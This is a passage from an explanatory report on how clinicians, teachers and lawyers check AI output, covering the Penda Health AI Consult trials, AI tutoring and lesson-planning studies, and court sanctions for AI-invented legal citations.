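| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because more of its patients attended the second clinic. Something similar may have happened in Kenya, where the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI. However, each estimate was very imprecise, and the statistical method makes them more alike.

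Neither result shows that AI changed the failure rate. The raw difference is only eight patients, which could easily be chance. The confidence interval for the adjusted ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data fit anything from a 45% fall in the odds to an 8% rise. Agweyu and colleagues put this at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

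AI had a clearer effect on the notes. The panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group. The software let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the wording. Neither the correct use of antibiotics for fever nor the treatment of high blood pressure improved.

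### When clinicians overrule good advice

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts, which signal a critical problem. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel found that 716 of their decisions about whether to follow the advice were not justified.

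In most of these 716 decisions, the officer must have failed to act on some or all of the advice. Officers complied fully in 195 cases, and even if the panel objected to all of those, which is unlikely when so little of the advice was bad, 521 would remain. Officers ignored only 232 alerts completely, so at least 289 of the 521 involved partial compliance. An officer might have changed the drug without ordering the recommended test.

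This is the strongest evidence from real patients that a professional's override can cause errors. Laws and codes treat the power to overrule software as protecting patients. Here, overruling it could protect patients from bad advice in 42 cases but deprive them of good advice in 918. The doctors in the CORA study also rejected many right answers, but they were answering multiple-choice questions. A hospital that counted overrides as proof of independent thinking would have counted hundreds of these mistakes as successes.

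The 71.6% figure needs some caution. The panel worked from records, while the officers had met the patients and may have known things they did not write down. Panel members also read the AI's advice before judging the officer's response to it, so automation bias could have affected them too. They reviewed only visits where the tool had raised a serious objection, so the figure does not apply to ordinary visits. The panel rated decisions and did not measure harm to patients.

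### Designing the tool with clinicians

In an earlier study, Penda's clinicians had also ignored many alerts until their managers stepped in. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave about half the clinicians in each clinic, chosen in effect at random, access to AI Consult. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

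Clinicians had to request advice from the first version of the tool, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version reviewed every visit automatically and used traffic-light alerts to limit interruptions. A green tick meant it had found no concerns, and a yellow bell offered advice the clinician could choose to open. A red alert opened a window that clinicians had to acknowledge before continuing, but they did not have to follow its advice.

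Penda's staff tested the design with clinicians and changed it repeatedly. They considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so they had the tool run whenever a clinician finished typing in an important field. An early version showed nothing when it found no problems, and clinicians waited in case an alert was coming, so Penda added the green tick. The tool also raised too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories, so Penda made the threshold for those alerts more lenient. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the tool flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

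Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. The tool also ran invisibly for the comparison group, so Penda could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. Even with the better design, the rate was at first 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to coach others, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed around 40% among those without it.

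This target is risky because accepting an alert lowers a clinician's rate whether or not the alert is right. It probably did more good than harm at Penda, because so much of the advice was sound, but a hospital that set the same target with a worse tool could train its staff to over-rely on it. The later trial added no incentives to follow the advice, which may partly explain why officers fully followed so few red alerts.

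Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of visits found errors in 20.5% of the diagnoses and 33.6% of the treatments that the tool had finally marked green. The error rates for red were much higher, at 46.2% and 68.1%. The colours were therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but a clinician who checked only the reds would have missed many errors.

### Fewer errors, but no clear change in patients' health

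The 108 doctors who rated 5,666 visits did not know which clinicians had AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group during the main part of the study, after the coaching began. In the first month, the AI group made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. When Penda phoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the comparison group said they did not feel better. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered.

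These results can both be right because one measures errors found by raters and the other measures whether patients still felt unwell. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. Combined with a 13% relative fall, this implies that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it. Yet only about one patient in 25 still felt unwell after eight days, so most of the errors did not stop people from feeling better within that time. Some were omissions, such as not telling the patient when to come back. Alastair Denniston, one of the later trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care get better without much treatment.

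Other errors cause harm later. OpenAI describes a patient whose anaemia the clinician left out of the diagnosis until AI Consult flagged it. If the anaemia were missed, such a patient might feel better within days, once her sore throat cleared up, but suffer from the anaemia months later. A phone call at eight days or a follow-up at 14 days would not record the benefit of catching it.

The raters also saw only what clinicians had written. AI Consult encouraged longer notes, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but only now recorded doing so would appear to have improved. When two raters assessed the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair by the usual statistical standard.

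Patients' behaviour is also an unreliable measure. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because they had expected a prescription and got one. A clinic that judged its AI tool by whether patients went elsewhere could encourage unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions.

Clinicians with the AI tool made fewer errors but spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. The gap was widest in visits where the tool ran most often. In the later trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

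The randomised trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended. Some officers in its comparison group had probably used AI Consult before, and anything they learned from it would have narrowed the difference between the groups. Penda's regular audits and feedback also left less room for improvement than there is at many clinics. Together, the studies support the claim that AI Consult improved what clinicians recorded, and probably some of their decisions. It is still unknown whether patients were healthier as a result.

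### Gaining and losing skills

Penda's clinicians seem to have learned from their tool. At the start of the earlier study, AI Consult's first response was red at some stage in 45% of the AI group's visits. By the end this fell to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. The first response about a decision comes before the clinician gets any advice on it, so this suggests that they were making fewer mistakes on their own. They may partly have learned to write notes that the software rated better, but Korom and colleagues found a similar fall when they looked only at treatment decisions.

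A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues found a change in the other direction. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can help by pointing them out on the screen. The researchers used past records from four centres to compare how well doctors did without the software before and after their centres began using it. The doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, according to The Hospitalist.

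Before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. HMP Global Learning Network reports a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this six-point fall, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

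Critics doubt that the software caused all of the drop in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI whose comments appear on Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI. The study also did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so those who had a colonoscopy without AI afterwards may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, says the study provides the first real-world data that "might potentially indicate" deskilling in this field. Her caution is fair, and the warning needs a better study, ideally one that randomly assigns doctors to regular practice without the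 software.

If the effect is real, it matters most when the software is unavailable or wrong, which is when Bainbridge expected operators to need the skills they had stopped practising. The two tools' designs may explain why they seem to have had opposite effects. AI Consult responds after a clinician has written something, so she has to think first and can compare her answer with the tool's. Colonoscopy software highlights things while the doctor is still looking, so he may come to wait for it. No study has tested this explanation by giving the same clinicians both kinds of tool.

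### Notes that clinicians correct

AI Consult reviewed notes that clinicians had written, whereas an AI scribe writes the note and the clinician checks it for mistakes. Agweyu and colleagues cite Takayama and colleagues' small randomised trial in Japan, which tested a version of this second arrangement. Notes that a language model helped to write and a clinician reviewed were better than notes by clinicians alone in every respect the researchers scored, with no loss of accuracy and no extra time.

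Such a result describes notes after correction, whereas Fox and colleagues' failure rate describes drafts that no clinician had corrected. Scribes could produce many faulty drafts and clinicians could still turn them into good notes, provided they have time to read them. A quality score can also hide a serious error, because a note may be complete and well organised but record a cancer in the wrong breast.

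The errors that matter for patients are those that remain in the notes clinicians sign on an ordinary day. To count them, a hospital would have to compare a sample of signed notes with recordings of the consultations. It would need to arrange in advance, with patients' consent, for the scribe company to keep the recordings.

### Tutors who approved every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a British trial in which 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, supervised LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. Their position was much the same as that of a doctor with a scribe. They worked with pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools through Eedi, an online maths platform.

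When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered help. It gave 91 of the 165 pupils a written hint. The other 74 chatted with a tutor, and for each session the platform chose at random whether the tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them. In LearnLM sessions the tutor could approve, edit or replace every draft, and took responsibility for whatever the pupil received.

The tutors approved 74.4% of 3,617 LearnLM drafts without changes. Most of their edits had little to do with mathematics. They changed the pace in 44.3% of edits, usually because LearnLM kept generating questions after the pupil had understood or lost patience. Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone, for instance by removing an emoji.

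The researchers report five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. But according to their description of the method, they looked for errors only among the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, so the count leaves out any errors in drafts that tutors approved. The true number may still be small, because LearnLM was given the question, the pupil's answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding.

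| Share of pupils who | Written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Pupils learned about as much from LearnLM with a tutor as from a tutor alone. The largest difference, 5.5 percentage points on the next topic, has a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so the true difference could be zero. The researchers calculate a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better on this measure, which is encouraging but far from conclusive. They work for the companies that made the model and the platform.

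No pupil used LearnLM without a tutor, so the trial cannot show how much the tutors' edits contributed. The edits may have been essential to keeping pupils interested, or pupils may have done as well with the unedited drafts. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had picked up new ways of questioning or explaining from the drafts. If they used these when tutoring without LearnLM, the comparison understates LearnLM's benefit.

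### Feedback that teachers left unchanged

Teachers using a different system left its drafts unchanged about as often. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, analysed records from Tutoria, a platform for marking short written answers, mostly in computer science and chemistry. Teachers labelled each answer correct, partly correct or incorrect, and a language model then drafted feedback for the student. Teachers sent 77.8% of the 1,349 drafts to students unchanged.

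Teachers varied widely around the average. About half of the 117 teachers never edited anything, while the most active tenth changed roughly two-thirds of their drafts or more. Some may never have edited only because they had few drafts to read. A teacher who changes 22% of drafts on average has about a 29% chance of changing none of her first five (0.78⁵).

When teachers did edit the feedback, they usually shortened it, from 48 words to 41 on average, and they often replaced an explanation with a short correction. This may have made the feedback easier to read, or it may have removed the part that would have helped the student most. Borchers and colleagues did not measure what students learned, so their records don't show which.

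A high approval rate doesn't show that teachers are careless either. If 78% of drafts are good, a careful teacher will leave 78% unchanged, but a careless one who edits at random might do the same. To tell them apart, researchers need to know which drafts were faulty. Teachers also can't detect some faults by reading a single draft. For example, Borchers and colleagues cite evidence that AI feedback can vary with gendered language in a student's work.

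### Time saved and lessons learned

Teachers also use AI to plan lessons, where they have more freedom to change or discard its output. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* describes a ten-week trial in English primary schools in autumn 2025. Researchers randomly assigned teachers to plan with Aila, a free tool built around the national curriculum, or to plan without it. Both groups could use other AI tools. The trial involved 464 teachers in 108 schools, according to the foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter*.

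Teachers with Aila spent about two and a half hours a week on preparation, 49 minutes less than those without it. Independent teachers judged the Aila group's materials to be no worse. Many teachers in that group had adapted Aila's output before using it in class, so the saving seems to already account for at least some of the time they spent correcting it.

The size of the saving is hard to explain, since teachers used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons. If a primary teacher gives 25 lessons a week, that is fewer than two lessons, which would have to take unusually long to plan without Aila for it to save 49 minutes. This is possible, because Aila is meant for planning from scratch and teachers found it most useful for unfamiliar topics. But the teachers recorded their own time in diaries and knew which group they were in, which could have exaggerated the difference. The foundation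 has high confidence in the result.

An earlier trial, with 259 secondary school teachers, found a similar saving. The foundation reported in *Teachers using ChatGPT* that teachers who planned lessons with ChatGPT and a guide spent 31% less time than those who planned without ChatGPT. In both trials, use of the tool declined over the ten weeks. Neither trial measured the effect on pupils' learning.

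A trial in Turkey had less encouraging results. It followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of private schools for ten weeks in 2025, according to The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. Researchers randomly chose some of the teachers to receive a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum. These teachers used it mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams.

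Pupils in the intervention group found lessons somewhat less enjoyable, interesting and important than pupils in the comparison group did. Average scores on external exams did not change, but both scores and confidence fell among pupils whose teachers had got weaker results before the trial.

Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that stronger teachers treat the AI's output as a first draft and rework it, while weaker ones use it unchanged. In the Aila trial, newer and less confident teachers benefited most from the time savings, but they may also be the least able to tell which parts of a plan need changing. That could make it hard to rely on teachers to rework the output.

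Sungu's explanation is still a guess, because the researchers neither watched lessons nor examined the materials, and the comparison teachers could use other AI tools. The study is also a draft that has not been peer reviewed, and its finding about weaker teachers comes from only part of the sample. Researchers could test the explanation better by recording what each teacher changed, as Tutoria does, and checking whether pupils learned more when their teachers changed more. They would still need to account for the possibility that better teachers may edit more and teach better for other reasons.

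## Court and disciplinary records of unchecked AI work

The tutors and teachers in the classroom trials sent most AI drafts on unchanged, and the researchers could not tell how many errors those drafts contained. Court records begin after a lawyer has signed and filed a document and someone has shown that part of it is false. The judge then wants to know how the false part got there.

### Why law has the fullest record

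Most court filings are public, and the opposing lawyer has a good reason to read them closely, because her client gains if the argument fails. Clinic notes have no such opposing reader. A false citation is also easy to prove. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a New York trademark case, Judge Failla looked up the volume and page given in one citation and found the middle of an unrelated criminal appeal.

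Anyone can now check legal citations for free. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, compares them with more than 18 million in its own collection and flags those it cannot find (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Judges also publish reasons for their decisions, so a sanction often comes with a detailed account of how the lawyer worked, sometimes given under oath.

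### What a signature certifies

The first widely reported case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline, because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, records that the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm, and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Willison (2025), who wrote about the case at the time, had expected the publicity to keep lawyers from making the same mistake.

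In US federal courts, the duty to check comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Invented judgments do not count as existing law. The federal appeals court that covers New York held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on. This is more definite than the "appropriate degree" of verification in the American Bar Association's Opinion 512, and it rules out checking only a sample.

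A lawyer can break Rule 11 without receiving a penalty. If the other side asks for sanctions, it must first give her 21 days to withdraw the document, and carelessness can then be enough for a penalty. If the judge raises the matter without a request from the other side, courts in New York also require subjective bad faith, which depends on what the lawyer actually knew. Most lawyers who file invented cases say they didn't know the cases were invented. A judge can still find bad faith through "conscious avoidance", which means that the lawyer knew something was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The judge in *Mata* relied on this and on the lawyers' misleading statements after the problem came up.

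English lawyers do not sign such a certificate, but their duties to the court have much the same effect. In June 2025 the High Court dealt with two cases together, known as *Ayinde*. In the first, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. She denied using AI. The judges reasoned that she had either knowingly cited false cases or used AI and lied about it, and that either would meet the threshold for contempt of court. They did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and questions remained about how others had trained and supervised her, but they referred her to the Bar Standards Board.

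In the second case, a solicitor filed documents citing 45 authorities, of which 18 did not exist. His client had found them with AI tools, and the judges thought it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research. They referred him to his regulator too. They said that guidance alone was not working, and that in future cases they would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had taken practical steps to prevent such filings.

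### How a client lost by default

In *Flycatcher*, lawyer Steven Feldman kept going after several people had told him to stop. He represented Affable Avenue, one of many sellers that a toy company had sued. In June 2025 he filed a brief asking the judge to dismiss the claim.

Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of at least 13 cited cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words quoted from them. MacMull said he would be ethically obliged to tell the court if Feldman did not. Feldman replied that he could not verify some citations because he had given up an expensive research subscription. He asked MacMull to check his new draft, and MacMull refused. Feldman then falsely claimed that he had already told the court about the problem, and MacMull reported it himself.

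Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not punish him. He answered a day late, compared legal writing to the work of scribes in ancient Assyria, and attributed to *Mata* a quotation that actually came from a law firm's article about the case. Failla warned him that new technology did not excuse him from verifying his citations, and set a date for a hearing. Before the hearing, he filed another brief citing a non-existent case, although several earlier filings in the lawsuit, including one of his own, had cited the correct case.

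At the hearing in August 2025, Feldman testified that he had found cases through Google and an AI-assisted research service, then put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs. He suggested that these reviews had introduced the errors, but Failla did not believe him. He admitted that he had never fully checked the citations himself. When Failla remarked that a quarter of his cases were hallucinations, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

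None of Feldman's three rounds of review was verification, because he never opened the cases. A Louisiana lawyer made a similar mistake in 2026. His law clerk had caught invented quotations in a first draft written by the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The filing contained seven false or misrepresented quotations, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

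Feldman could have checked his citations at a bar association library, which gave him free access to the main legal databases, but he told the court he had not had time to go. Time pressure is a real obstacle to checking, but it was a weak defence here because a lawyer can leave out a citation he cannot verify. A doctor with a full waiting room has no similar option, because the patients still need care.

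On 5 February 2026 Failla struck out Affable's filings and entered default judgment against it, so Affable lost without a ruling on the merits of its arguments. Judges reserve this penalty for extreme cases. She weighed Feldman's bad faith, the burden on everyone else, the repetition, his failure to correct the errors and the likelihood of more. The repetition counted most. She found that he knew, or was aware of a high probability, that using AI as he did would produce false citations, and she had told him so herself before the last two filings. She also said she did not object to lawyers using AI for research and writing.

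Affable had not written any of the briefs, but American courts treat clients as bound by what their lawyers do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes that Affable's remaining remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice. To recover anything, Affable would probably have to show that it would have done better with a competent lawyer, and Feldman would have to be able to pay.

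Failla had already ordered him, on 9 October 2026, to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's work in exposing the false citations. She cut the fees by 10%, largely because a lawyer practising alone could not easily afford them. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that Feldman argued the work was unnecessary, and that Failla disagreed because courts depend on other lawyers to point out false citations. The firm suggests that the award may give opponents a financial incentive to look for such citations. That incentive will do little for people without a lawyer, who are the least able to tell that the other side's cases are false.

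### Larger penalties on appeal

Five weeks after the default judgment, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three other states took a similar position. Judge Bush (2026) wrote the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. Two Tennessee lawyers had filed briefs in three related appeals over a city fireworks show. The judges found more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact, excluding possible typing errors.

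The Sixth Circuit ordered two lawyers to supply copies of every authority they had cited, and to explain how they had checked their briefs and whether they had used AI. The lawyers did not comply. They said the order was void because the court's clerk had signed it, and accused the court of harassing them. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court never expressly found that AI had produced the citations. The court did not need to, because lawyers must personally read and verify every citation, wherever it came from. The judgment may therefore not help an investigator find out which tool failed.

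The decision separates two kinds of penalty. Under the appeal courts' Rule 38, judges can make a lawyer pay the other side's costs for a frivolous appeal, even if the lawyer did not mean it to be frivolous. They can also fine the lawyer, but only under the court's inherent powers, which require bad faith. In the Sixth Circuit, bad faith means that the case had no merit, the lawyer knew or should have known that, and the lawyer had an improper purpose. The judges found all three. They fined each lawyer $15,000, ordered the pair to pay the other side's legal fees and twice its costs in all three appeals, and referred them for possible discipline.

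Bush and his two colleagues set the fines high partly because smaller ones had not stopped such cases. But these lawyers were unusual. A lower court had suspended one of them for five years for lying to it, and Tennessee's Supreme Court had publicly censured the other in 2017. The penalties are therefore a better guide to how courts treat defiance than to what a careless lawyer who admits the mistake can expect. Unlike Failla, the judges did not sanction the client, because they had no evidence that he had taken part.

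### Reviewers who relied on one another

Feldman worked alone, but *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, an Illinois case from December 2025, involved a firm of about 440 lawyers and several layers of review. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* describes how each layer failed.

A partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT to draft part of a post-trial filing. She told the court that she knew such tools could hallucinate but had not understood that they could invent cases. She knew that other partners, including the lead lawyer, would review her work before it went to court, and she expected them to find any errors. They did review it, but the lead lawyer assumed that the citations were sound and said that he had not regarded looking up the cases as part of his final review.

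Two reviewers who each independently catch 80% of false citations would together miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If neither opens the cited cases, every false citation gets through, however many partners read the prose. Gaube and colleagues saw the same risk in a hiring system with two overseers. A firm can avoid it by naming the person who looks up each citation, which takes very little effort.

The firm could not credibly claim to be unaware of the risk, because several of its lawyers, including the drafter, had published articles on the danger of using AI without checking it. An earlier policy had required approval from the firm's leadership and its IT department before anyone used AI in a brief. The policy in force at the time only required lawyers to review the output meticulously, which left the checking to the drafter, who had the most reason to trust her own draft.

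The lead lawyer argued that there was one bad citation among 58. The opposing lawyers then found 14 places where the cited cases did not support what the filing said, and further hallucinations in two earlier filings. The judge fined the firm $50,000 and one of its lawyers $10,000. He thought the worst misconduct came after the bad citation was discovered, when the lawyers had time to find and disclose all the errors but did not. A firm that finds one invented case should therefore recheck the whole document before it apologises.

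Checks can also fail when lawyers from different firms share a case. A lawyer from another state usually needs local counsel, a lawyer licensed in the local court, to join the case and sign the filings. Local counsel may see a brief only hours before the deadline. Keckley (2026) reports for Law360 that a Delaware judge found in November 2026 that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had said that he received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

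This is a sensible way to treat someone with little control. The local lawyer still broke the rules, because his name was on the brief, but the people who had time to check it paid the money. In Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock was less forgiving. The Straits Times reports that after lawyers on both sides of a case cited non-existent authorities, she fined four of them $8,000 in total, barred two from her court for two years, and warned of the risk of acting as a "rubberstamp" for another firm. A local lawyer who gets a brief too late to read it can refuse to sign, but may lose the work, and the client may miss the deadline.

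### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, began his database of hallucinations in law in April 2025 because he could find little data on them. Willison noted that it held 116 cases from 12 countries that May. By early June 2026 it had about 1,600 from 35 countries. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total on 23 November 2026 as 2,334.

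Most of these cases involve people representing themselves. Hicks puts the number that involve licensed lawyers at more than 800 worldwide. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in the copy of 10 October. Of 1,492 entries, 885 concerned people without a lawyer and 587 concerned lawyers. (The few others include experts and judges.)

| Year of decision | US entries involving a lawyer |
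|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

Few of these cases ended like *Flycatcher*. Only 116 of the 587 entries, about one in five, record a professional sanction. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 entries, with a median of $3,000. The amounts include both fines and awards of legal fees. Many other entries record a warning or an order to explain.

Lee (2026), a barrister, keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. He knew of two or three British cases in February 2025, and his list reached 100 entries in October 2026. By his provisional count, 64 concern people representing themselves, 18 concern lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. The list includes suspected and disputed cases, so its total is not comparable with Charlotin's.

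The number of new cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. He credits better AI models and tools, which is plausible, but decisions lag well behind filings, and many of the 2026 decisions concern documents from 2025. Feldman, for example, filed his first false brief in June 2025, and Failla ruled in February 2026. The counts for the latest quarters may also grow as Charlotin learns of decisions he missed.

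Specialist software has not removed the problem. Magesh and colleagues found in a 2025 article that legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% (cited in UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). Those tools may have improved since, but a lawyer who uses one still has to read the cases it cites.

### What the count leaves out

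Charlotin does not think hallucinations are a major problem, because there aren't that many cases. He may be right, but his database can't show how common they are, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. If American lawyers had made a million such filings by October 2026, that year's 361 decisions would amount to about one for every 2,800 filings. With 100,000 filings, it would be one for every 277. Both figures would leave out false citations that nobody noticed, that an opponent let pass, or that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them.

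For the same reason, the split between lawyers and other people does not show who makes more errors, as Lee says of his own percentages. People without a lawyer may use AI more, check it less, or face opponents who are better equipped to catch their errors. American cases dominate Charlotin's list partly because American court records are easier to search.

The database is also weighted towards the errors that are easiest to prove. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports how the website LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors in such cases. The table lists these results with ways to catch each type of error, mostly based on Hicks.

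| Error | What catches it | Share of recorded errors |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking up the citation | 53% |
| A real case does not support the point | Reading the case | 26% |
| The quotation is not in the judgment | Searching the judgment | 20% |
| A later court has set the case aside | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case | Not given |
| The brief concedes a point needlessly or drops a strong argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Not given |

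The last two errors may be common. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to concede, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. These mistakes look like ordinary legal writing and rest on real cases. An opponent has a reason to expose an invented case, but one who notices a needless concession will accept it and say nothing.

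If better models invent fewer cases, Charlotin's quarterly count will fall even if the subtler errors stay as common. A lawyer who has learned from the sanctions to look up every citation will avoid the most common penalty, but she may still miss an error that loses her client's case.

### Consultants, clinicians and teachers

Outside the courts, the closest parallel comes from consulting. In July 2025 the Australian government published a review of its welfare compliance system that Deloitte Australia had written under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a colleague of his with a book she had not written, on a subject outside her field. He found about 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o,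 and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte did not say that AI had caused the errors, and the department said the recommendations still stood.

This case resembles the legal ones because the report was public, anyone could look up its references, and someone who knew the field read it. If the department had kept the report to itself, the false references could have stayed in it for years. The penalty was commercial, though, and no rule required a named consultant to certify that the references existed.

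Medicine lacks most of these conditions. Notes are confidential, patients may never read them, and the scribe company has often deleted the recording that would prove an error. Malpractice claims take years, and many settle in private. The few complaints about AI that have reached the General Medical Council are allegations, not findings. Journalists brought the false diabetes diagnosis in London and the psychedelic mushrooms in Australia to public notice. A version of Charlotin's database for doctors would therefore have very few entries, however many errors doctors had signed off.

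Regulators can also act against a tool's maker. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 outputs, which his office considered probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. Hospitals that had relied on its figure would have expected the summaries to contain almost no severe errors for doctors to catch.

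In education, the best-known disputes concern teachers who accused students of using AI on the basis of AI detectors, programs that estimate how likely it is that AI wrote a text. In May 2023 an instructor at a Texas university used ChatGPT as a detector, pasting in his students' essays and asking whether it had written them. ChatGPT has no record of what it wrote for other people, so its answers were worthless. The university later cleared several of the students.

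Institutions have made the same mistake on a larger scale. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university disputed the total but said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. Some students had to hand over notes and search histories to clear themselves, and some waited months for a result. The university stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

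When most students are honest, even an accurate detector flags many essays that students wrote themselves. Suppose that AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays, and that a detector flags 80% of those and 1% of the honest ones. It flags 890 essays, and 90 of them, about one in ten, are the students' own work. A teacher cannot verify a flag by looking something up, as a lawyer can with a citation, so she has to find other evidence.

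In December 2023, Turnitin flagged a pupil's history project at Hingham High School in Massachusetts for possible AI use. His teacher then checked its revision history and found that he had spent about 52 minutes on it, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The project also cited books that did not exist. His parents sued the school over his punishment, and in November 2024 a federal judge refused to order the school to change his grade.

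## Surveys and testimony on pressure to adopt AI

Steven Feldman told the New York court that he had not had time to check his citations. He practised alone, so no employer had set his workload. Most professionals have an employer or a few large clients who influence how much work they do, how quickly they do it and, increasingly, whether they use AI.

### How pressure reduces checking

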